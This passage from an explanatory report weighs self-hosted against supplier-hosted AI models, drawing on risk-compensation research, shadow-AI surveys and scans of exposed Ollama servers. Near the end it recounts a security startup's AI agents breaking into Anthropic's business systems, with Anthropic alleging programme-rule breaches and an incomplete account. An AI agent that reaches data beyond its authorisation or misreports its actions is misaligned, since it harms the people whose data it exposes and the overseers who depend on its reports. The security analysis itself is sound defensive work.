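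The companies may have meant what they told a16z. They may have wanted control but tried the open models of 2024 and found the capability gap too large. Some may have got enough control from a contract or a private cloud account. But if a survey only asks whether control is important, its results can't distinguish a firm that would give up 10 points of quality for control from one that would give up nothing.

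Purchases can set a lower limit on what control is worth to a buyer. A customer who pays OpenAI's 10% surcharge for a chosen region values data residency at least that much, unless the law requires it. The organisation in the earlier example that paid an extra $1.8 million a year to self-host valued control at least that much, if it understood its costs. The number of customers who pay each premium would be much better evidence of demand for control than the number who agree that sovereignty matters.

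### Measuring willingness to pay

A choice experiment can estimate how much buyers value control before they have had to pay for it. Researchers show managers pairs of offers and ask which offer in each pair they would buy. One might be a hosted model that does 90% of the work well for $750,000 a year, and the other a model on the organisation's own machines that does 85% well for $1 million. Because the offers vary, the researchers can work out how much weight managers give to each feature.

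A common version of the method gives every offer a score:

Score = a × quality + b × control − c × price

Quality is the percentage of work done well, and control is 1 if the model runs on the organisation's own machines and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers choose the values of a, b and c that best fit the managers' answers. Control is then worth b/c in money, or b/a in percentage points of quality.

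In a hypothetical result, each percentage point of quality adds 0.1 to an offer's score, control adds 0.6, and each $100,000 of yearly cost subtracts 0.2. Control is then worth $300,000 a year, or 6 points of quality. Under the usual statistical model, 65% of managers would choose the offer with control if quality and price were equal. If that offer were 10 points worse in quality at the same price, only 40% would choose it.

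The same experiment could separate the four kinds of control. One offer might keep data in the buyer's building but let the supplier change the model, while another might guarantee the same version for five years on an outside host. Researchers could also vary the developer's nationality and reputation. Nagle and Yue could not separate these factors using purchasing records, because brand, nationality and open weights tend to occur together in real products.

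The main weakness is that the managers spend no real money. People often claim to value privacy more than their behaviour suggests. In a 2017 study by Athey, Catalini and Tucker, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology readily gave up their friends' email addresses in return for pizza. Students sharing addresses are a poor comparison for a bank buying software, but a bank's head of security may still choose the controlled model every time in a questionnaire, because he spends no money and another department would have to use the model.

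Researchers could reduce this problem by making some of the choices real. A hospital group about to buy a model could agree in advance to accept one of the experiment's offers, picked at random, on the terms its managers had chosen. The managers would then have to live with the worse summaries or the higher bill.

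## Why safeguards can lead people to take more risk

In the calculations so far, the chance and cost of a leak are fixed once an organisation has chosen a system. But staff who believe that a contained model is safe may give it records they would never send to a hosted one. Researchers use the term risk compensation for people taking more risks when a safeguard protects them, which can offset some or all of the safety gained, or even leave them less safe than before. Most of the evidence for it comes from research on car safety.

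### Peltzman and car safety rules

In 1966 the United States issued its first car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other protective devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules, and his estimate was almost the same as the number who did die. The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman argued that drivers were less careful because they had less to fear from a crash.

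Other economists soon disputed the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that the rules led to some careless driving, but that the safety devices saved far more lives than this driving took. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. However, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests had found some offsetting, though these tests used totals for whole states or countries. Such totals also change with the weather, the economy and drink-driving, which makes the effect of a safety rule hard to isolate.

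Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules and dispute only how much.

### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went much further, arguing in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are willing to accept. In his view, if a new device lowers the risk of driving below that level, people drive faster or further until the risk returns to it.

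The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. An open window cools a room for a while, but the heating runs until the room returns to the set temperature. Only changing the setting has a lasting effect. On this theory, employers should reward workers for avoiding accidents instead of relying on better equipment. The theory also implies that a contained AI model would not reduce leaks for long unless staff came to care more about them.

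Drivers respond to their surroundings. The encyclopaedia cites German taxis with anti-lock brakes, which had as many accidents as those without because their drivers were more careless. In New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Wilde attributes this to Swedes' fear of the new arrangement, which lasted until they found it less dangerous than expected.

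All of this also fits the weaker theory that people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, point out that accident statistics can show what happened after roads became safer or more dangerous, but not whether individual drivers have a target level of risk. Wilde's theory allows deaths per mile to fall for decades, because people may use the extra safety to drive more miles. That makes the theory very hard to refute with road data.

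### Racing drivers

Stock car racing data avoids many of the problems of ordinary traffic data because the same drivers race similar cars on the same tracks, mostly in dry weather, and the organiser, NASCAR, decides what safety equipment they use. Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) used NASCAR records from 1972 to 1993 and found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 10% fewer injuries per accident and 2% more accidents, total injuries still fall by about 8%. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes Sobel calling this "a win-win situation", since fans enjoy crashes and fewer drivers get hurt.

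Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found a larger response, with up to 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% gain in safety, according to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). Three safety improvements, including softer track barriers, together led to 3.6% more wrecked cars. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers' behaviour completely offset the safety changes made from 1963 to 1973, which on average left the number of driver casualties the same.

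Protecting drivers can also endanger other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, examined one large change in NASCAR's safety rules. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, identifies this change as the introduction of a device that protects the driver's head and neck. Accidents on the track increased, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the device did not protect.

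Racing drivers are an extreme case because a little more speed can win a race, whereas an ordinary commuter who drives as fast as possible saves only a few minutes. Racing is therefore good evidence that risk compensation exists but poor evidence of how large it is elsewhere.

### Seat belt laws

Ordinary drivers seem to compensate much less. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them adopted seat belt laws in that period but in different years, which made it possible to separate the effect of a law from national trends.

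The study tested whether seat belts lead to careless driving by looking at deaths among people outside the cars. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers take more risks, more of these people should die. Seat belt use had no statistically significant effect on their deaths. It clearly saved people inside cars, where each extra percentage point of use prevented about 136 deaths a year.

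Some earlier studies found that higher seat belt use was associated with more deaths. Cohen and Einav think this was largely because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so they considered only changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. When they repeated some of the earlier analyses this way, the apparent effect on pedestrians and cyclists was no longer significant.

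Laboratory evidence that Cohen and Einav cite suggests that seat belts prevent 40–50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. Belted drivers would need to have 67–100% more accidents of the same severity to cancel that benefit for themselves. But even a 5% increase would harm pedestrians, who get no protection from the belts.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%. Four or more years after such a law took effect, occupant deaths per mile were still 8–9% lower. Wilde's theory would be consistent with this result only if the law had made people drive about 9% more, which seems unlikely.

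Anderson and colleagues mostly found no effect on deaths among people outside cars. But in three of the four analyses that gave populous states more weight, upgrading a weak law to a strong one was associated with more of these deaths. There were only about 5,000 of them a year, compared with 35,000 among car occupants, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

Benedettini and Nicita (2011) found that when Italy introduced a points system for driving licences, drivers compensated for greater seat belt use by taking more risk. A 1% fall in seat belt offences went with 0.13% fewer deaths and injuries among car occupants but 0.18% more among other road users. Accidents still fell by 10%, perhaps because the points system also punished other offences.

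Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most road-safety research can't measure how drivers respond to safeguards. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, and drivers in a simulator know they can't get hurt. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in comparisons of state totals before and after a change in the law, though these can answer only a few questions. Like a researcher with only crash reports, an organisation that studies only its data leaks learns nothing about the risks its staff took without consequences.

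### A model in which safety backfires

A simple model shows how risk compensation can more than cancel a safety gain even if nobody makes a mistake. A user chooses C, which stands for how capable a system is or how widely it is used. A higher C brings more benefit but makes a disaster more likely. S stands for how much safety work has gone into the system. The user chooses C to maximise

Expected benefit = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

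The first part, e^(−C/S), is the chance of avoiding disaster. It is 100% when C is zero and falls as C rises, more slowly when S is high. The second part, C + k, is the benefit if there is no disaster. A disaster has a value of zero, so k is how much better it is to go without the system than to suffer a disaster.

Suppose the user raises C slightly. The benefit grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of avoiding disaster shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/S. It is worth raising C until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is therefore

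C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the system is too dangerous to use and the best choice is zero. Otherwise, putting S − k into the first part of the formula gives e^(−1 + k/S) as the chance of avoiding disaster.

When k is 0, the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−1), or 37%, whatever S is. A user whose system is twice as safe uses it exactly twice as much, which cancels the whole safety gain. The 37% depends on the formula. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − C²/S instead, it comes to 67%, again whatever S is.

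When k is 1, more safety makes disaster more likely. At S = 2, the user chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding disaster. At S = 4, the user chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47% because use has tripled while safety has only doubled. More safety raises the chance of avoiding disaster only if k is negative, meaning that going without the system is worse than a disaster.

When k is 1, the user still gains from the extra safety and willingly accepts the higher risk, because the expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89. The higher risk becomes a problem for society when a disaster also harms other people, such as the spectators and pit crews at a race.

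The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the benefit grows without limit as C rises. The second is that users were holding back because of the risk, so a safer system lets them do what they already wanted to do. The last column of this table drops the first assumption by supposing that nobody gains from raising C above 3.

| Safety (S) | Choice of C without a limit | Chance of avoiding disaster | Chance if C cannot usefully exceed 3 |
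|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

With the limit, the user reaches maximum use at S = 4 and stops compensating for added safety, so any further safety reduces the risk in full. Air travel probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, so later improvements made each flight much safer.

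A sharp limit is a simplification. The benefit usually levels off gradually, so a safer system may still encourage slightly riskier use even near the maximum.

The model also assumes that users know how safe the system is. If they think it is twice as safe as it really is, they choose C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, they choose 3 instead of 1, and their chance of avoiding disaster drops from 61% to 22%. A manager who thinks that a server in the basement can't leak data is also overestimating its safety.

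Whether a safeguard encourages more use also depends on what it protects. In the formula, extra safety helps most at high levels of use, which gives people a reason to use the system more. A safeguard that protects only existing use gives them less reason to expand. For example, software that removes patients' names from discharge letters makes it safer to process those letters, but not to add psychiatric notes.

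### Whether anyone is holding back

An obvious objection to applying this model to AI developers is that few of them show much restraint. If they already build and release the most capable systems they can, safety improvements won't lead them to take more risk, and safety research will reduce the overall danger. Much of that research also reveals how dangerous systems are, which could make developers more cautious.

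Developers' restraint may be weak now, but it could become much stronger. Once a system promises enormous benefits and also carries a serious risk of catastrophe, its developer has a good reason to hold back. A safety improvement could then persuade the developer to go ahead.

Anthropic was showing at least some restraint by 2026, when it sold Claude Fable 5 to the public only with strict classifiers. The classifiers probably made the company willing to sell it more widely. This fits the idea that safeguards can lead people to take more risk, but it doesn't mean the total risk was higher than if Anthropic had not released Fable 5 at all.

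Organisations that deploy AI often hold back for a different reason: they don't want to expose their data. A law firm that keeps client files out of a hosted model may be keen to use AI on them, and will probably start if it installs a contained model. A company that already sends all its documents to a hosted model has much less room to compensate by sharing more, so it should get nearly the full safety benefit of containment, though its staff could still let the model do more without supervision.

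### Competition between developers

Competition can strengthen risk compensation, because a developer that refuses extra risk may lose to one that accepts it. The research group Modeling Cooperation and the political scientist Robert Trager built an interactive version of a model by Trager and four colleagues. In this model, each company chooses between safer systems and better-performing ones. After a safety breakthrough, a company could offer the same performance at lower risk, or it could accept more risk to get ahead of its rivals. If all the companies accept more risk, the benefit of the breakthrough can disappear completely.

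As in the simpler model, companies stop compensating for added safety once they have no more performance to gain. If they already offer the highest performance they can afford to build, a safety improvement always reduces the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are careless, because they weren't limiting performance for the sake of safety. When companies are fairly careful, small improvements may achieve nothing and only large ones are sure to help. The model assumes that a safety breakthrough does not also help companies build more powerful systems. If it does, some compensation will occur even among companies already at their performance limit.

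In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and the winner of the competition is decided in a particular way.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gets a similar result for two countries racing to use a new technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker but safer version, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a country its best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would harm both countries.

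In one example, the countries are only moderately hostile and one is ahead. Both countries use the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per use. Between about 17% and 20%, the country that is behind prefers to wait. Above 20%, the leader waits too. A safety improvement that moves the risk from just above 17% to just below it makes the race more dangerous, because the second country starts using the powerful version too. Once both countries are using it, further improvements reduce the danger. More hostile countries both start using it at a higher level of risk, because they are more willing to gamble on winning.

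These models leave out most of what real companies and governments do, and their exact thresholds depend on invented numbers. Their logic could still apply to organisations that buy AI. If one law firm uses a contained model to search client files in minutes, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if their servers are poorly secured.

### The control paradox

The research closest to the choice between hosted and contained models concerns personal privacy. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether people reveal more about themselves when they feel in control of their information. The 2010 draft describes three online surveys of university students. The surveys varied how much control students had over whether their answers would be published, but not how much they had over who could see the published answers or how those people could use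 them.

Students with more control over publication were more willing to disclose sensitive information, even when the risk was the same or higher. The researchers call this the control paradox, because people given more control can disclose so much more that they end up more vulnerable than they would have been with less control. The students seem to have focused on the decision they controlled and paid too little attention to what other people might do afterwards.

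Containment could create a similar false sense of security. A hospital that runs its own model controls whether patients' letters leave the building, but it needs separate controls on which employees can search the letters and what an AI agent can do to the records. A doctor who knows that the hospital runs the model may paste in a psychiatric history without asking who can read the chat logs. Zero data retention could have the same effect on staff who hear that nothing is stored and don't know which features still make copies.

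The comparison has limits because the students were revealing their own secrets in a survey, whereas a doctor is handling someone else's and can lose her job for doing it carelessly. She may be more cautious than the students were, but she also suffers less than the patient if the information gets out.

### From individuals to organisations

The studies of drivers and students measure how individuals respond to their own risk. In an organisation, different people make the decisions that one driver makes alone. The head of security chooses the safeguard, a manager decides which work to automate, and staff decide what to type. Someone who never hears about a safeguard can't respond to it, so an unannounced improvement to a firewall should lead people to take less extra risk than an announcement that the new assistant is completely private.

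Organisations can also limit compensation in a way that is difficult for road-safety regulators. In the model above, a rule like the Bonn hospital's ban on autonomous clinical decisions caps C. If the cap holds, a safer system can't lead to riskier use beyond that point. However, the cap also rules out some uses that would have been worth the risk.

On the other hand, organisations may be less careful than drivers because much of the harm falls on other people. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Stafford and colleagues distinguish this from risk compensation, in which the safeguard makes the harm itself less likely. Seat belts can lead to risk compensation, and car insurance to moral hazard. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) examined American states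 from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths.

Cyber insurance could have a similar effect on firms. It pays part of the cost of an attack or a leak, so an insured firm has less reason to spend money on preventing one. Insurers can counter this by refusing to cover firms that lack basic security. To measure the overall effect, researchers could track the same firms' security spending and handling of data before and after they bought insurance, while accounting for the fact that firms expecting trouble are more likely to buy it. This would mainly measure moral hazard. To test for risk compensation, researchers would need to compare what staff entrust to a system before and after it becomes safer, with the insurance unchanged.

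A safety improvement can succeed even if it leads people to use a model more. A hospital may buy a contained model so that it can use AI on patient records. Giving the model more sensitive data then brings benefits as well as risk, and any assessment of the safeguard should count both.

In the earlier invented example with a $100 million leak, the contained model was worth $0.45 million a year more than the hosted one. It cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, which reduced the expected loss from $2 million to $0.5 million. If staff responded by giving it so many more sensitive records that a leak would cost $190 million, the expected loss would rise to $0.95 million. This is still less than half the hosted model's expected loss, but the $0.45 million increase would erase the contained model's advantage unless the extra records made its work more valuable. Risk compensation that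 cancels only 30% of the safety gain can therefore be enough to change which model the organisation should choose.

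## How organisations behave once a model is contained

Containment can lose its value for reasons other than misplaced trust. Staff who find the contained model too weak may take confidential work to stronger outside tools, and the organisation may protect its own server less well than a supplier would have.

### Whether people trust a contained system with more

Some of the closest evidence comes from programmers. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit which files the agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. In Anthropic's own use, the agent then asked people for permission 84% less often. Anthropic deliberately replaced human review with containment. This may be a good exchange, because people who see dozens of requests an hour start approving them without reading. But a sandbox stops only actions that cross its boundary, so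 the agent could still damage a file it is allowed to edit without anyone having reviewed the change.

People also supervise a tool differently as they get used to it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. The study measured familiarity with one tool and did not consider where the model ran.

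In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used AI in office work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its answers. But this was confidence in the quality of the answers, and staff may trust a system to keep information confidential without believing it is accurate.

If staff do confuse the two, the harm could be large, because containment protects data but doesn't make a model more accurate. In the earlier invented example, the hosted model gets 10% of a million pieces of work wrong and the contained model 20%. If staff catch nine errors in ten, they miss 10,000 of the hosted model's errors and 20,000 of the contained model's. If they relax and catch only eight in ten of the contained model's errors, they miss 40,000.

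### An experiment on containment itself

None of these studies compares the same staff before and after their organisation moves to a contained model. An open-weight model would allow a clean comparison, because the organisation could use it first through an outside host and then on its own server without any change in its answers.

Suppose a hospital group uses a model in 40 departments through an outside host, then moves them all to its own server on the same night. It tells a random half of the departments immediately and the rest three months later, and it keeps the rules about what staff may enter the same for everyone. If the informed departments then enter more psychiatric notes than the others, the likely cause is their belief that the system has become safer.

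Software could count the prompts that contain sensitive details, and the IT department could log requests to give agents more permissions. To measure how well doctors review draft letters, researchers could plant errors in the drafts and count how many the doctors catch. A second person would remove any that remain before the letters reach a patient. If doctors normally catch 80% of planted errors, the researchers would need about 290 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. They would need more in practice, because one careless doctor may miss several.

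This design would miss decisions that managers make. A hospital board that trusts its new server may change the rules to allow whole patient records into the system. To measure such changes, researchers would have to follow many organisations that moved at different times, much as Cohen and Einav compared states that adopted seat belt laws in different years.

### Staff who use stronger tools anyway

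Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and published the results in 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking their employer's rules on it. Some had uploaded sensitive company information to free public tools. The true share could be higher, because people may hide such behaviour even in a survey.

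Network traffic data can show AI use that people don't admit to. Netskope, which sells software for controlling network traffic, reported in January 2026 that 47% of generative AI users at its customers used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. The share who used accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%, and 9% used both kinds.

The share of AI users using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, but the number of people using them nearly doubled because the average organisation had three times as many AI users. For every 100 AI users in the first year, 78 used personal accounts; a year later there were 300 users, of whom 141 did. The lower share is therefore not clear evidence that approved tools succeeded. Netskope also counted an average of 223 data rule violations per organisation each month, twice as many as a year earlier.

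IBM's yearly study of data breaches covered 600 organisations in 2025, all of which had suffered a breach. One in five had a breach that involved shadow AI, and breaches cost about $670,000 more on average where shadow AI was common. Because the study included no organisations without a breach, it can't show how likely shadow AI is to cause one. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weak security in general, which would raise their costs anyway.

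A contained model should drive more people away if it is noticeably weaker than the tool on their phones, but these surveys and traffic counts did not separate organisations by where their approved model ran.

### How a fifth of the staff can cancel the gain

In the invented example with a $100 million leak, the contained model cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5% and is worth $0.45 million a year more than the hosted one. If 20% of the staff, who do 20% of the work, move to personal accounts on stronger tools, their work becomes as good as it would have been with the hosted model. This recovers $0.2 million of the $1 million in lost quality, so the organisation is $0.65 million a year better off than with the hosted model, before counting any new leaks.

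If the yearly chance of a serious leak would be 3.25% with everyone using personal accounts, a fifth of the staff using them adds 0.65 percentage points. This costs $0.65 million a year and cancels the advantage. If the chance were 7.5%, the same fifth would add 1.5 points and bring the total back to 2%, the level without containment.

| Share of staff who leave | Leak chance with personal accounts that cancels the net advantage | Leak chance with personal accounts that cancels the whole cut in risk |
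|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 3.25% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 3.75% |

A personal account probably carries more risk than the 2% for the approved hosted model, because the employer has no contract with the supplier and can't delete the chat history when an employee leaves. The gain can disappear even if nobody is reckless. The table also assumes that the people who switch to personal accounts handle material of average sensitivity. If they switch because their work is difficult, and the difficult work involves the most sensitive documents, a smaller group could do the same damage.

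Some staff would use unapproved tools whichever model the organisation chose. Only the extra departures that the weaker model causes count against containment.

### Bans and better approved tools

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provides some evidence about what people do when they lose a tool they like. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy used software that gets around internet blocks.

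An employer has more control over its own laptops than Italy had over home computers, but it has less control over its employees' phones. In Software AG's 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers, 46% said they would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. Survey answers have no consequences, though, and many might obey a real ban. Blocking AI tools on the company network could also make shadow AI harder to measure, because an employee who photographs a contract with a phone leaves no trace in the network's records.

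Netskope's figures fit the idea that approved tools draw people away from personal accounts, though many of its customers were probably blocking personal tools at the same time. A stronger test would be to give some departments a better approved model, leave the blocks unchanged, and see whether traffic to personal accounts falls.

In the example with a 7.5% leak chance, bringing back three-quarters of the departed staff would cut expected losses by about $1.1 million a year. An organisation with a contained model could spend part of that saving on a hosted model with private terms, for the work its own model does badly. If it only upgrades the contained model, it will have to keep doing so, because staff will compare that model with the ones they currently use at home.

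### Model servers open to the internet

An organisation that runs its own model takes over work the supplier used to do, including installing security fixes, deciding who can log in and watching for misuse. Security researchers can detect one kind of failure from outside by scanning the internet for model servers that anyone can reach.

Many of these scans look for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the observations. By one classification, 56% were on networks that include home internet connections, so a large share may be hobbyists' computers.

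*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a smaller number from a single day's scan: the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. Germany had the most, with 1,306, followed by China and the United States. The two projects counted over very different periods, so the lower count doesn't mean that the problem has shrunk.

Rapid7 also read the list of models on each server and found signs of outside access on 4,209 servers (54.8%). Strangers had left markers on many servers, and some markers from June were still there in November. On 55 servers, model names contained hidden paths to files such as password lists. This suggests what the intruders wanted, but doesn't show that they got it. More than a quarter of the servers had models of the kind used to search documents, and Rapid7 suspects many of those connect to internal files.

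Some of the servers may send their owners' text off-site. The model lists on 79% of all the servers included at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in to that service, or whether the owner or a stranger had added the cloud model to the list.

Attackers find such servers quickly. The security company Vectoral put 14 decoys online in late October, and *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the first malicious request came within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, about 1,100 per decoy per day. Roughly three-quarters only checked what was there, such as which models and versions were running. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes more determined attackers, who had adapted their software to the inner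 workings of each service.

An attacker who gets in can use the model at the owner's expense. If the model can also call tools, the attacker may be able to make it read files or run programs, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. More than 48% of the servers it found advertised this ability. But Ollama takes this information from the model, so it shows only that the model can call tools, not whether the owner has connected any.

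Commercial suppliers look for abuse, close accounts and limit how fast each customer can send requests. An organisation that hosts its own model has to build its own monitoring. If a marker left by a stranger is still on a server five months later, the server probably isn't monitored.

The software around the model can also lack security fixes. Censys counted nearly 268,000 reachable systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 the previous October, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). The largest group, nearly 114,000, ran n8n, which connects AI agents to other software. About two-thirds of those used versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw. Censys did not establish how many an attacker could break into, and some of the increase must reflect wider use of these products.

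Nobody can calculate the yearly chance of a leak from these counts, because a scan finds only the servers that owners have left reachable. It would miss the Bonn hospital's server, which is behind a firewall. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives a rough idea of how many servers there might be in total. Of the organisations whose cloud accounts Wiz examined during 2025, 63% hosted models themselves. But 18% of those had models only because other companies' software included them, and an organisation that doesn't know it has a model is unlikely to be protecting it.

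Each buyer has to judge whether its own team will do better than these owners. In the earlier example, raising the contained model's yearly leak chance from 0.5% to 1.5% tripled the break-even leak cost to $210 million. One badly configured server could easily raise the chance by that much.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Suppliers suffer break-ins too. On 26 October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they got in through ordinary third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

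Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputes how serious it was. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives both sides in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post. According to Anthropic, the researchers reached some business contacts and basic account records of customers, but no prompts, answers, source code or model weights. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

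Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other companies' products. If so, the 12 hours cover only the part that worked. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who report security flaws, but Anthropic accuses it of breaking some of the programme's rules, leaving out part of what it did and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

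Anthropic and Cathedral each have an interest in their own version. Anthropic's customers trust it with confidential text, and Cathedral sells AI security tools. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that investors already value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

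The case supports self-hosting less than it first appears to. A hospital that runs its own model still buys personnel and billing software from other companies, so the same kind of attack could work there, and patient records might be easier to reach from those systems than prompts were at Anthropic. The intrusion does show that a leading AI company can lose control of information about its customers even when their prompts stay safe. A law firm that wants to hide its use of AI on a case would care about that, but most customers would care much more about their prompts.

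### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose a hospital discovers that one of its model servers is open to the internet. The engineer who set it up may have knowingly left it without a login, thinking that a system inside the hospital didn't need one. That is risk compensation, because feeling safe led to the careless choice. Or a department may have set up the server without permission because the approved model couldn't handle its work, which is displacement. The engineer may also have wrongly believed that the server was closed.

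It is easy to expose an Ollama server by accident. Ollama requires no password, but it normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many people run it inside Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs. Cornelißen explains that the standard example for doing this makes the server reachable from other machines, and that Docker sends the traffic around a common Linux firewall. An engineer who follows the example and then blocks the port in that firewall may reasonably think the server is protected, even though other machines can still reach it.

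| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Staff enter more sensitive data after hearing that the system is private | Explain which risks remain, and limit data and permissions in the software |
| Displacement | Use of outside tools rises when a stronger hosted model comes out | Offer an approved tool that can do the work |
| Lack of skill | Mistakes fall when the product's default settings change, whatever staff believe | Use safer defaults, scan from outside, or pay a specialist to run the server |

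The evidence suggests that servers are left open mainly because of their owners' level of skill and the software's default settings. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports on a scan by the security company Intruder, which found more than 5,200 Ollama servers and got answers from 1,652 of them without logging in. Of more than 12,000 reachable servers running Open WebUI, a chat page for self-hosted models, only 24 lacked a login. Open WebUI requires a login unless somebody turns it off. If owners left servers open mainly because they felt safe, we would expect many more Open WebUI owners to have turned it off. The two groups of owners may differ, since Open WebUI serves mostly people and Ollama mostly other software, but that alone can't easily explain why 32% of the Ollama servers were open compared with 0.2% of the Open WebUI servers.

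Marr also blames haste, as companies rush to adopt AI before their competitors do. A hurried engineer may know how to close a server but never get round to it. In that case, a product that is closed by default would help more than further training.

The wrong remedy can fail or make things worse. A warning about leaks won't help with an engineer who thinks the firewall is working. If a department needs a better model, a stricter ban may push its staff to use private phones, where the organisation can't see what they send. If staff already enter too much information because they trust the system, a more capable contained model gives them a reason to enter even more.

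## What makes buyers pay for control

An organisation may know all these risks and still not buy the model that suits it best, because each person involved in the choice bears only some of the consequences.

### Who takes the blame

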